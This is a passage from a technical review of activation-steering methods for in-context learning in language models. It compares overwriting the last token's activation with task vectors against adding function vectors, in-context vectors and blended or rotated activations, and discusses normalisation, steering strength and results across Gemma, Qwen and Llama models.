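4. The layers above $L$ cannot recover the information from other tokens.

If all four premises hold, overwriting lowers accuracy, and an operation that keeps $h$ may avoid the loss. The second premise follows from the algebra. The third holds by design for query-specific information, because the source prompt contains a dummy query, but it fails for a matched patch. The first and fourth depend on the model and task. Task vectors succeed on simple tasks, so at least one of these two premises is usually false there, and the argument can only apply to harder tasks such as counting.

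The sentence can also mean that state formed in the source run never reaches the receiving run. Because the residual stream accumulates, $s$ still contains most of what the source run's early layers wrote at the last token. But an overwrite at the last token leaves behind the source run's state at other positions, above all at the examples. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* cites several earlier studies that found that task information gathers at the label tokens. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* therefore also patched those sites, copying the activation at every example's answer into a run with equally many examples but random answers.

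The choice of method depends on which meaning is right. If overwriting erases the receiving run's own state, adding should do better. But if the missing state was never copied from the source run, adding a vector at the last token won't copy it either, and both methods should fail on the same tasks. Li and colleagues probably meant the receiving run, since they turn next to additive injection.

One result is consistent with an overwrite leaving some state behind. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) used a matched patch, so the source activation held nothing from a dummy query. Replacing the last token's activation at one layer still gave under 2% of the gain from patching that layer and all the remaining ones. They tested only two combinations of model and task, at layers 7 and 8, where information about the task may not yet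 have reached the last token.

### Whether there was anything to erase

The weakest part of the loss argument is its first premise, that the receiving run in the example with coordinates had already counted two colours. Its prompt contained only a list of words and a cue for an answer, with no request for a count. Below layer $L$, the activations depend on that prompt alone, so unless the model happens to infer the task, nothing would lead it to count colours rather than, say, translate the words or continue the list. A more realistic starting point is $h=(0,5,0)$. The overwrite then erases the query coordinate, which attention can restore, and there is no partial count for it to destroy or for addition to preserve.

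I would put the likely loss somewhere else than at the last token in any case.

Dai and Fan found that in three of their six models the count builds up across the positions of the items, and that the model reads it from those positions at mid-depth and only then passes it to the last token. Shifting the count at all the item positions moved the answer by 0.2 to 0.5 per item, while edits at the last token had little effect. Their prompts asked for the count, so the result does not show what a model does with a list when no one has set the task. It does suggest that an overwrite at the last token can leave a partial count, where one exists, unchanged.

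The objection covers only task-specific results. A model may represent "gold" as a colour regardless of the task, and this information stays at the word's own position, where the overwrite cannot change it. In some receiving runs, the model also has a task to work on. LLaMA 30B hardly needed examples to name the first item of a list, so its last token may well have held useful partial results by layer $L$, but overwriting that token's activations did no visible damage. Models can also often infer the task from prompts with shuffled labels, so an overwrite there can erase more useful information than in a zero-shot prompt.

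Erasure can be useful. When Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and the vector of another, the last token probably held the state of the task in the examples, and the overwrite removed it. Adding the vector would have left that state in place, and the vector would have had to outweigh it.

Overwriting or adding at the last token after layer $L$ also cannot change what the earlier layers did, and it cannot change how the model processed the query's own tokens at any layer. In an ordinary run, those tokens come after the examples and can take in information from them. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) identified a critical window of layers in which a question's tokens absorb information from the preceding context, after which the answer is set. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) found a similar order in Gemma-2 2B, where tokens mostly take in their context in the lower half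 of the layers and the model gathers the results in the middle and upper layers.

In a receiving run without examples, the model processes the words "snake, gold, indigo" through all these layers with no indication that the task is to count colours. If it normally marks or tallies the colours at the words themselves, the last token will later attend to words that carry no tally. Neither overwriting nor adding activations at the last token can supply that tally, so the later layers would have to do the counting.

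## Adding a vector to the activation

An added vector has to supply only what is missing from the activation at the last token, while an overwrite has to supply everything the later layers need there. Ideally, the added vector would therefore contain the task and nothing else. Todd and colleagues aimed for something close to this when they developed function vectors, in the same year that Hendel and colleagues published task vectors.

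They first tried a cruder vector, the last token's whole activation averaged over many antonym prompts. When they added it at layer 12 of GPT-J on prompts without examples, the model gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This showed that the activation carried something about the task, so they looked for the part responsible.

### Building a function vector

Only attention can bring information from the examples to the last token, so Todd and colleagues looked for the task in the outputs of single attention heads. GPT-J has 448 of them, 16 in each of its 28 layers. For each task $t$, they ran the model on a set $P_t$ of 100 prompts with ten examples each. With $a_{\ell j}(p)$ for what head $j$ of layer $\ell$ adds to the last token of prompt $p$, the head's average output on the task is

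$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p).$$

To find the heads that matter, they ran the model on a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled labels and replaced the output of one head with its average for the right task. They then measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y_q$ rose. With $f(p)[y]$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$ after prompt $p$, this gain, the causal indirect effect, is

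$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y_q] - f(\tilde p)[y_q].$$

This step is a small overwrite that changes one head's output and leaves the rest of the residual stream unchanged. Shuffled prompts work well here because they have the same format as the real ones, so a gain is more likely to come from the task than from the format.

Averaging the gain over 25 shuffled prompts per task, and over 18 tasks in the case of GPT-J, gives a ranking of the heads. Even GPT-J's most influential heads raised the probability by only about 0.05 each. The function vector sums the average outputs of a set $\mathcal{A}$ of top heads:

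$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The same set of attention heads is used for every task, and only their average outputs differ. The set has 10 heads in GPT-J, where accuracy on most tasks levelled off at about that number, and 100 in the largest Llama 2. In the receiving run, Todd and colleagues added $v_t$ to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of GPT-J and layer 26 of the largest Llama 2.

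Some of GPT-J's ten heads are well above layer 9, one of them in layer 24, so adding the vector at layer 9 puts their output into the stream much earlier than in a normal run. Todd and colleagues also tried adding each head's average at its own layer. This reached about the same peak accuracy on most tasks, though it did worse on English to French and better on the past tense. The timing seems to matter little for accuracy, but adding everything at one layer creates a state that never occurs in an ordinary run.

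Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, computed a function vector from each single prompt, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, an older relative of the Gemma 3 models on which function vectors had restored nothing. They also computed a separate vector for each example by blocking attention so that the last token could attend only to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full prompt's vector. Adding this sum to zero-shot runs gave most of the accuracy that the full prompt's vector gave. So the examples' contributions to a function vector are roughly additive even when no one intervenes on the model.

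Wang and colleagues multiplied each vector by a scaling factor and scored it by its best accuracy over all the layers and factors they tried. This score is at least as high as the accuracy at any single setting they tried, so it isn't comparable with results at a fixed layer and scaling factor.

### What function vectors achieved in 2023

Todd and colleagues reported these averages over six tasks, among them antonyms, capitals and translation into French:

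| Model and intervention | Zero-shot | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 5.5% | 39.1% |
| GPT-J, average whole activation added | 9.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 57.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 8.2% | 52.3% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector added | 83.8% | 96.5% |

The figures count only queries that the model answered correctly with ten examples. Accuracy with examples is therefore 100%, so each figure is already the share of that accuracy recovered. Dropping this filter changed GPT-J's results only slightly.

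The function vector closed 55% of GPT-J's gap in the zero-shot setting and 85% with shuffled labels. The difference between settings is much larger for the average whole activation, which closed 4% of the gap in the zero-shot setting and 66% with shuffled labels. Testing it only on shuffled prompts would have made it look like a decent method.

Results also varied by task. In one set of zero-shot tests on GPT-J, the function vector reached 83% on capitals and 20% on the past tense. It had little effect on a few other tasks, such as synonyms and the sentiment of film reviews.

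### How the added vector acts on the query

Adding a fixed vector cannot by itself turn words into their antonyms. Suppose $w$ and $w'$ are the vectors for "up" and "down", and adding $v$ to either gives the other. Then

$$w + v = w' \quad\text{and}\quad w' + v = w,$$

so $2v = 0$ and the two words would have the same vector. Todd and colleagues concluded that a function vector starts a computation in the later layers, and that those layers find the antonym.

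Two of their observations fit this. The vector had almost no effect when they added it in roughly the last third of the layers, where little computation remains. Its effect also depended on the query. When the query was "South Africa", the vector for capitals raised the log-probability of "Pret" (the start of "Pretoria") by 4.7, but that of "London" by only 1.3.

This does not show that the later layers used the query information that the addition preserved at the last token. They could also have fetched the query again through attention, as they must after an overwrite with a dummy query.

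A vector added late in the model works differently. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained vectors with reinforcement learning to improve a model's answers to math problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vector for the last layer mostly made the model begin its answer with "To". Appending "To" to the prompt instead gave about three quarters of the gain, so the vector's effect need not have involved a task state.

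Adding a vector leaves the receiving run's activation in place, so the vector may conflict with another task. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J sentences of the form "The word x can be understood as a synonym for" and added the antonym vector at the last token of the prompt and at every token the model generated. The model produced the right antonym within five tokens in 53% of cases, compared with 2% without the vector.

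Additions can also accumulate, whereas a second overwrite at the same place deletes the first. Todd and colleagues used this to make a vector for naming the capital of the last country in a list:

$$v_{\text{last, capital}} = v_{\text{last, copy}} + v_{\text{first, capital}} - v_{\text{first, copy}}.$$

On GPT-J, the composed vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 15% for the function vector extracted from the task's own examples and 32% for putting those examples in the prompt. The same method failed at translating the last word into French, where it reached 6% accuracy while examples in the prompt reached 45%. Adding vectors in this way works when the model handles choosing an item and transforming it as sufficiently separate steps, but there seems to be no way to tell in advance when it does.

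### Fitting the vector to the operation

A task vector and a function vector each suit a different operation, so they are not interchangeable. The invented example of counting colours shows why. The components of $h=(0,5,2)$ and $s=(4,1,0)$ represent the task, the query and a partial count, in that order. Let $v=(4,0,0)$ be a vector that holds only the task.

| | Whole source activation $s$ | Task-only vector $v$ |
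|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| Adding | (4, 6, 2) | (4, 5, 2) |

Adding $v$ supplies the task and changes nothing else, whereas overwriting with $v$ removes even information that $s$ would have restored, such as the expectation of a short answer.

Adding $s$ looks almost harmless here, since the query coordinate only rises from 5 to 6. The example leaves out everything the two runs have in common, though. Give both activations a fourth coordinate for the format of the prompt, with a value of 6:

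$$h + v = (4,5,2,6), \qquad h + s = (4,6,2,12).$$

Adding $s$ counts the format twice. The task makes up $4/9 = 0.44$ of the first vector, which has length 9, but only $4/14.1 = 0.28$ of the second, which has length 14.1. Later components take a normalised activation as input, so they respond more to these shares than to the raw values.

A line of algebra makes the problem clearer:

$$h + s = 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(h+s).$$

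Adding a whole activation is the same as averaging the old and new activations and doubling the length of the result, so the next component receives roughly a half-finished overwrite. This may explain why the average whole activation did so much better with shuffled labels. In that case, the receiving run's activation already resembled the source run's in most respects, so going halfway could be enough. From a zero-shot prompt, the halfway point may still be too far from a state the model can use.

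If Todd and colleagues took GPT-J's average activation from layer 9, where they added the vectors, it lacks the output of several selected heads that come later in the model. The function vector includes that output, so its advantage could come from this later information as well as from cleaner content.

A function vector also holds information besides the task. When Todd and colleagues translated the vector for capitals directly into words, the top results were Moscow, Bangkok and Paris, so the vector also promotes capitals in general. They then constructed vectors with nearly the same top 100 words as the originals. The constructed vector for antonyms reached 5% accuracy, compared with 48% for the original, so most of the original's effect came from something other than those words.

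Subtracting a baseline is a simpler way to remove shared content. Let $\bar s$ be the average activation over prompts with examples, and $\bar h$ the average over prompts without them. Adding the difference gives

$$h' = h + (\bar s - \bar h) = \bar s + (h - \bar h).$$

The right-hand side shows that adding the difference overwrites the average receiving activation with the average source activation and keeps everything specific to the current prompt. In the example, averages of $\bar s=(4,1,0,6)$ and $\bar h=(0,1,0,6)$ would give a difference of $(4,0,0,0)$, because the format is the same in both and cancels. The difference also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, such as their length.

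*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) builds its vectors similarly, from a neutral baseline and sentences that mention a concept such as Paris.

### How strongly to add

The right strength for the added vector depends on layer normalisation, which in a common form divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Doubling the residual stream therefore leaves a component's normalised input almost unchanged, so each part of the activation affects that input in proportion to its share of the whole.

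This has a consequence for additive injection that the formula $h + \alpha v$ hides. The old content stays in the sum at any strength, but its share shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. The last three columns below give the example's coordinates after scaling the activation to unit length:

| $\alpha$ | $h + \alpha v$ | Task | Query | Partial count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 5, 2) | 0 | 0.93 | 0.37 |
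| 1 | (4, 5, 2) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 2 | (8, 5, 2) | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 5 | (20, 5, 2) | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 10 | (40, 5, 2) | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

At ten times the strength, the query's share has fallen from 0.75 to 0.12, although its raw value is still 5. In the limit,

$$\frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert} \to \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \quad\text{as } \alpha \to \infty,$$

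and the next component receives what it would have received after an overwrite with $v$.

How fast this happens depends on the relative strength $\eta = \alpha\lVert v\rVert / \lVert h\rVert$. If $v$ is at right angles to $h$, as in the example, scaling to unit length multiplies the old content's share by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\eta^2}}.$$

An $\eta$ of 0.5 preserves 89% of the old activation's share, an $\eta$ of 1 preserves 71%, and an $\eta$ of 3 preserves only 32%. So $\eta$ must be moderate for an experiment with additive injection to test whether keeping the old activation helps. If the vector has no effect until $\eta$ is large, the experiment comes close to testing an overwrite.

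A very strong addition is worse than an overwrite in one respect, because the oversized vector reduces the weight of what later layers write as well as what earlier layers wrote. Suppose an attention head in a layer after the injection fetches the query and adds 5 to the query's coordinate. After the overwrite with $s$, this gives $(4,6,0)$, in which the query's share is 0.83. After the addition at $\alpha=10$, it gives $(40,10,2)$, in which the share is 0.24. The residual connections also carry the added vector to the output, so *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the model's final scores under steering into a part from $\alpha v$ itself and a part for every other effect of the addition.

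A raw value of $\alpha$ says little, because the length of activations varies between layers and models. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which steered the tense and aspect of verbs, needed factors of 5 to 25 on Llama-8B and much larger ones on Qwen-7B, whose activations are generally longer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore states strength as a fraction of the current activation's own length:

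$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

It tries values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) adds the same vector for every prompt and reports its length relative to a typical activation at that layer. Either convention lets a reader judge how much of the old activation remains. The second is closer to the method of Todd and colleagues, who added function vectors without rescaling them to match each prompt's activation.

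Function vectors have a natural strength of 1, since they consist of outputs from the model's own heads. But activations tend to grow longer with depth, so heads in later layers may produce longer vectors than is usual at layer 9. Adding their outputs there, even at strength 1, could give them more weight than they have in an ordinary run.

Normalisation can also weaken a vector in ways that its length does not fully explain. When Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors for layers 23 and 24 averaged only about 21% across six mathematical benchmarks, while those for layers 22 and 25 averaged 36% and 38%. Adding layer 24's vector just after the next layer's first normalisation, instead of before it, restored most of the lost performance. A search over layers can therefore find a layer that works poorly next to one that works well, and the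 normalisation between them may be the cause.

### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Vectors*, proposed an additive method that shifts the activations of all tokens at all layers. Despite the name, the model does not process the examples as a prompt. It processes each input $x_i$ and each output $y_i$ separately, for example an offensive sentence and its polite paraphrase. The experimenter records the last token's activation at every layer and joins them into one long vector, $h(x_i)$ or $h(y_i)$. The in-context vector is the direction of unit length along which the outputs differ most from the inputs:

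$$h_{\mathrm{ICV}} = \arg\max_{\lVert u \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \left(u^{\top}\big(h(y_i) - h(x_i)\big)\right)^2.$$

For a new query, each layer $\ell$ and token $t$ receives the layer's own segment of this vector, scaled by $\lambda$. A second step then restores the activation's original length:

$$\tilde h_{t,\ell} = h_{t,\ell} + \lambda h^{\ell}_{\mathrm{ICV}}, \qquad h'_{t,\ell} = \tilde h_{t,\ell}\,\frac{\lVert h_{t,\ell}\rVert}{\lVert \tilde h_{t,\ell}\rVert}.$$

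Liu and colleagues report that adding a vector works better than putting examples in the prompt on tasks such as detoxifying sentences and changing their style. Those tasks have a consistent direction, from rude to polite or from informal to formal. The antonym task has no consistent direction, because the pair "up → down" gives the difference $d$ and "down → up" gives roughly $-d$. A shift that moves one word towards its antonym therefore moves the other away from it.

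A more basic reason not to treat the method as restoring a task state is that the model never infers the task from a prompt with examples, so there is no source run with a task state to restore.

Rescaling the activation to its old length hardly affects what the next component receives, because normalisation would have removed the extra length anyway, but it does affect the balance with later layers. After the strong addition, rescaling turns $(40,5,2)$ into $(5.3, 0.7, 0.3)$. If a later head then adds 5 to the query coordinate, that coordinate's share is 0.73, compared with 0.24 without rescaling.

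Rescaling shrinks the old query information from 5 to 0.7 in absolute terms, so later layers depend more on fetching it again. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared additive steering with and without the original length restored, holding the direction of the result fixed. At high strengths, restoring the length often harmed the model's fluency and general knowledge more than leaving the vector long, so rescaling does not fix an addition that is too strong.

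### Partial overwrites

Between the two operations lies a blend of the old and new activations:

$$h' = (1-\beta)h + \beta s = h + \beta(s-h).$$

With $\beta=0$ the activation doesn't change, and with $\beta=1$ the blend overwrites it. With $\beta=0.5$ the example gives $(2,3,1)$, which keeps half of the source's task coordinate and more than half of the original query coordinate. Unlike adding $s$, blending doesn't count shared content twice, so a format coordinate that is 6 in both activations stays at 6.

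The blend can therefore test whether overwriting erases something useful. If accuracy rises when $\beta$ is slightly below 1, the old activation may have contained something useful. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because lowering $\beta$ also weakens the task signal.

Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, used a related method at all layers of Gemma-2-2B. They shifted every token's activation $a_t$ towards a reference $r$, by a multiple $\gamma$ of the difference between $r$ and the prompt's average activation $\mu$. Then they blended the shifted activation with the original, using a weight $\alpha$. Written out, the two steps reduce to one:

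$$a_t' = \alpha\big(a_t + \gamma(r-\mu)\big) + (1-\alpha)a_t = a_t + \alpha\gamma(r-\mu).$$

Only the product of the two settings affects the result, so tuning them separately tests the same interventions more than once. Even at full strength, each token's activation keeps its deviation from the average, so the method is closer to adding a difference of averages than to overwriting the activation.

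Their best version gave fully correct answers to 13% of 260 factual questions that the model had got wrong. But the reference came from a text that contained the correct answer, so the result shows that answers can be transferred but is not evidence about task states.

An experimenter can also erase a single direction and preserve the rest. This suits receiving runs that already have a competing task. With $u$ for a unit vector along that task's direction,

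$$h' = h - (u^{\top}h)\,u + \alpha v.$$

The second term removes exactly as much of the competing task as the activation contains. Subtracting a fixed vector for that task is riskier because the amount may be wrong for a given prompt. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, subtracting the full vector for the old tense or aspect lowered performance by an average of 4% on Llama-8B and 12.5% on Qwen-7B. Removing only the component along that vector's direction avoided most of this harm. For task states, the main difficulty is finding $u$, and a decoder cannot be relied on to supply it.

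## Comparisons of overwriting and adding

Li and colleagues overwrote activations with task vectors in one experiment and added function vectors in another, using the same 14 short tasks. The two experiments differ in much more than the operation, as do those in the larger comparisons other groups have made since 2024.

### Failures on the same tasks

Li and colleagues had 512 pairs of queries and answers for most tasks. They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the listed one, so they marked valid but unlisted antonyms and translations wrong. This affects recovered accuracy less than raw accuracy, because they graded the runs with examples the same way.

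A task is classed as hard to transfer if vectors from prompts with 32 examples recover less than half of the accuracy at every model size. On Gemma 3, only counting colours and counting fruit meet this criterion. On the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, four tasks meet it: counting colours, counting fruit, translating English words into French, and choosing the first of five words.

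Neither translation nor choosing the first word requires a running count, and both transferred well on Gemma 3, so the need to track intermediate results can't explain all the failures. The argument that overwriting loses task state is also hard to apply to choosing the first word. That word remains at its own token, which an overwrite at the last token doesn't change, so it is unclear which partial result the overwrite would have destroyed.

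Li and colleagues modified Todd and colleagues' method for making function vectors. They selected a separate set of attention heads for each task, with 16 heads on the smallest Qwen3 model, 32 on the middle one and 64 on the largest. They then used at most 50 queries per task to search for the best layer. Like task vectors, the function vectors worked at the last colon but mostly failed at other tokens. They also had similar limits on longer answers.

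In the text, Li and colleagues write only that restoring the hard tasks with function vectors "remains challenging". They show the accuracies for individual tasks in charts without numbers, so it is difficult to tell whether adding helped a little.

We would expect both overwriting and adding to fail if neither transfers the missing state from the source run. But adding a function vector can also fail for other reasons, such as the selected heads not carrying enough information about the task. The shared failure is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that overwriting erases something useful in the receiving run.

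On Gemma 3, function vectors failed even on the 12 tasks that task vectors restored. There is therefore no working additive method to compare with overwriting on these models, whose counting failures prompted the loss argument. Li and colleagues suspect that the models need a stronger vector because of how they normalise activations and because their residual streams grow in magnitude with depth.

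Loos (2026), in *Can one extract and inject task vectors in language models?*, repeated the overwriting experiment on Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. On language tasks such as antonyms, translation and capitalisation, task vectors recovered 74 to 115% of the accuracy the models reached with eight examples. On algorithmic tasks, such as counting, reversing lists and extracting list items, they recovered only 15 to 28%. Accuracy with the vector rose with model size on the language tasks, from 32% to 62% and then 87%, but did not clearly improve on the algorithmic tasks.

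The replication supports a gap between kinds of task but doesn't establish exactly where it is. Loos used only 20 test items per task, so a vector that gets 15 right scores 115% if the examples get 13 right. Loos also overwrote only the middle layer, without searching for a better one. This may be why extracting list items failed for Loos, while Li and colleagues could restore the task of choosing the first, middle or last of five words on the same family of models. Loos did not test adding.

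### Variation between models

Four tasks were hard on Qwen3 and two on Gemma 3, which suggests that difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) studied this on a much larger scale in *Steering off Course*, with 36 models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Their 11 tasks were antonyms, the past tense, capitals, and translation between English and four other languages in both directions. None of these tasks involves counting or lists.

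For every combination of model and task, they compared the best accuracy with a vector to the accuracy with five examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of combinations in which the recovered accuracy exceeded each threshold:

| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector added, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector added, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
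| Task vector, overwriting | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

Overwriting recovered no more than half of the accuracy in almost a third of the combinations, even though these are simple word tasks and the search covered every layer. A failure on a counting task therefore needs an explanation specific to counting only if the same model does well on most other tasks. Gemma 3 does, with 12 successes out of 14.

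Which operation looks better depends on the tuning. Task vectors beat function vectors at default settings but lose to them after a full search. Da Silva and colleagues varied only the layer for task vectors. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads and the strength, with eight values for each, which makes $32 \times 8 \times 8 = 2048$ settings for a model with 32 layers.

Da Silva and colleagues report the highest accuracy that any setting reached on the test items, so searching more settings inflates the result more. If the true accuracy were 30% at every setting, each test had 50 items, and the errors were independent, the best of 32 settings would come out about 13 percentage points too high, and the best of 2,048 about 22. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real bias is smaller, but it still favours function vectors. They also did not run task vectors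 on Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, so the results for the two methods cover different sets of models.

Some of the variation was related to model size and training. Task vectors worked reasonably well on all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Models trained further after pretraining, for example by instruction tuning, responded better to function vectors than their base versions did, but worse to task vectors. Comparing the two methods could therefore give different results on a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

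The search over heads shows that a function vector's effect can depend heavily on how many heads it includes. Translation out of English was hard to restore with function vectors in many models, but it improved when the vector included 64 or 128 heads instead of 32 or fewer. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. GPT-J needed only two heads for nearly its best result on the same task. Function vectors may therefore have failed to restore English-to-French translation on Qwen3 simply because Li and colleagues included too few heads, between 16 and 64.

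### Strength and the Gemma models

Da Silva and colleagues multiplied function vectors by factors from 0.5 to 64, because the summed output of a few attention heads can be small in norm compared with the activation it is added to. Scaling helped in many models, but results on Gemma 2 still varied and were especially poor for the 27-billion-parameter model.

But adding can work in the Gemma family. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, took the average activation over 15 prompts with examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. On Gemma-2-9B, adding this difference at the last token almost always gave the correct plural. The vectors were about 280 long, compared with 10 to 13 on a Mistral model of similar size. A difference between whole activations grows with the activations, while a sum of selected heads' outputs may not. This fits Li and colleagues' suspicion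 that their function vectors were too weak for Gemma 3, but no one has shown that the same holds for the newer models.

A very strong addition works much like an overwrite, so multiplying the added vector by a high factor makes comparisons between the two methods harder to interpret. Da Silva and colleagues' best results come from a search that allows such factors. Without knowing each added vector's length relative to the old activation, we cannot conclude from a success at a factor of 32 or 64 that keeping the old activation helped.

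### Prompts that already name the task

Nadaf ran the experiment on 12 tasks and six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task there were eight prompt wordings. The accuracies below are averages over these wordings, at the best layer and strength:

| Task | Accuracy with the added vector |
|---|---|
| Plural of a noun | 85 to 100% |
| Past tense | 82 to 98% |
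| First letter of a word | 36 to 78% |
| Capitalising a word | 41 to 87% on Llama and Gemma, 3 to 9% on Mistral |
| Reversing the letters of a word | 3 to 39% |
| Category of a thing, such as "animal" for "dog" | 9% on the Llama base model, 90% on the Gemma base model |

The task that failed most consistently was algorithmic, as in the overwriting experiments. But capitalising, which also operates on letters, worked well on two of the three model families, although Nadaf had predicted near-zero accuracy for it on all three.

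Every prompt here names the task, as in "The plural of {X} is", unlike the bare queries in the other studies. The model can therefore form a task state without help, and the vector may strengthen that state instead of restoring a missing one. Accuracy with the vector correlated strongly with accuracy without it, at 0.72 to 0.87 across the six models. On average, the vector raised accuracy by 25 to 41 percentage points.

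This makes Nadaf's setting a good one for testing whether overwriting erases useful information. When the prompt names the task, the last token's activation may well contain useful partial results by a middle layer. The argument that overwriting causes a loss assumes such results exist, which is its weakest premise for a zero-shot prompt. Overwriting the last token's activation with one from a run on another query would show whether erasing those results does any harm.

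Nadaf overwrote activations for another purpose, using two runs that already had an added vector. One run's vector was extracted with the same wording as the prompt, and the other's with a different wording. Nadaf copied the activation at each layer from one run to the other and measured how much accuracy this recovered. For plurals, the past tense, first letters and antonyms, recovery was complete at some layer on four or five of the six models. For reversing words and changing the sentiment of a sentence, recovery was zero at every layer on five models.

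The overwrite here transferred an effect that adding had produced, so it was bound to do poorly on the tasks where adding had barely worked. The tallies also need some caution, because Nadaf excludes tasks with an average accuracy below 10% but counts categories on the Llama base model, at 8.5%, among the successes.

### What changes besides the operation

Da Silva and colleagues write both methods as one formula:

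$$h_\ell \leftarrow \alpha h_\ell + \lambda v .$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the old activation, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the vector. Overwriting sets $\alpha$ to 0, and adding sets it to 1. Crossing these two values with the two kinds of vector would give four conditions. Da Silva and colleagues ran only two, task vectors with $\alpha=0$ and function vectors with $\alpha=1$, so a difference between their results may come from the vector or from the operation. They also used five examples for the task vectors and ten for the function vectors, and chose the best layer for each method separately. Li and colleagues' comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the vector from that of the operation.

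Changing only the vector can have a large effect. Todd and colleagues found that function vectors did far better than averages of whole activations on the same zero-shot prompts.

In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared two additive methods on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat and found that the better method depended on the kind of task. Function vectors did better on antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalising words. In-context vectors did better at making toxic sentences polite and at continuing negative sentences positively. On the continuation task, function vectors moved the model away from the desired behaviour.

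Even this comparison changed several things at once. Brumley and colleagues added the function vector at one layer and the in-context vector at all layers, and they tuned the strength of only the in-context vector. When they moved the function vector from a layer a third of the way through the model to a later middle layer, its performance on the behavioural tasks rose by about 10%, but its accuracy on the word tasks fell. So using a fixed layer can favour one group of tasks over another.

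Results from separate papers seem to favour overwriting when the vector is a whole activation. Hendel and colleagues restored most of the accuracy by overwriting, while Todd and colleagues restored very little by adding. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the loss argument. But the papers used different tasks and models. A whole activation is also poorly suited to adding, so filling in the two missing conditions of the formula would not give a fair test either.

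### Replacing the activation in chain-of-thought experiments

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of overwriting itself. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% of a set of school mathematics problems with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, but only 8.7% when the prompt asked for the answer alone. The experimenters then overwrote the activation at the last token of the answer-only prompt with the activation of a single token from the written steps for the same problem.

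For 99.5% of the problems, at least one such overwrite led to the correct answer. This figure overstates how well the method works, because a chain of 180 tokens and 16 layers allows 2,880 attempts. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. On average, a single overwrite succeeded 20% of the time in early layers and about 30% of the time in middle and late layers.

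As a control, Mehrafarin and colleagues also took the overwrites that had succeeded and replaced the inserted activation with a random vector of the same length. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of these cases. A random vector carries no information about the problem, so part of the benefit of overwriting may come from erasing the original activation, which adding does not do. Overwriting may remove the effect of the instruction to give only the answer, which the model may have gathered at the last token.

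The control includes only problems on which overwriting had already worked, so they are probably easier than average, and the model would have solved some of them without intervention. Still, the control suggests that erasing the old activation can help, as it may have in Hendel and colleagues' test with conflicting tasks.

The content of the activation also mattered. When the model had room for a long answer, the best combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the chain worked for 71 to 80% of the problems, while no combination from a later quarter worked for more than 24%. If an overwrite led the model to write out its full reasoning, the answer was correct 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% if the model gave little more than a number. The useful activations therefore seem to get the model to work through the problem more often than they supply the result. But the source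 and receiving runs always used the same problem, so the experiment does not show whether an activation from one problem would work on another.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed the write itself. They rotate the activation $h$ towards a vector $v$ and keep its length. With $\hat h$ and $\hat v$ for the two directions at unit length and $\theta$ for the angle between them, the new activation is

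$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\left(\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat h + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,\hat v\right).$$

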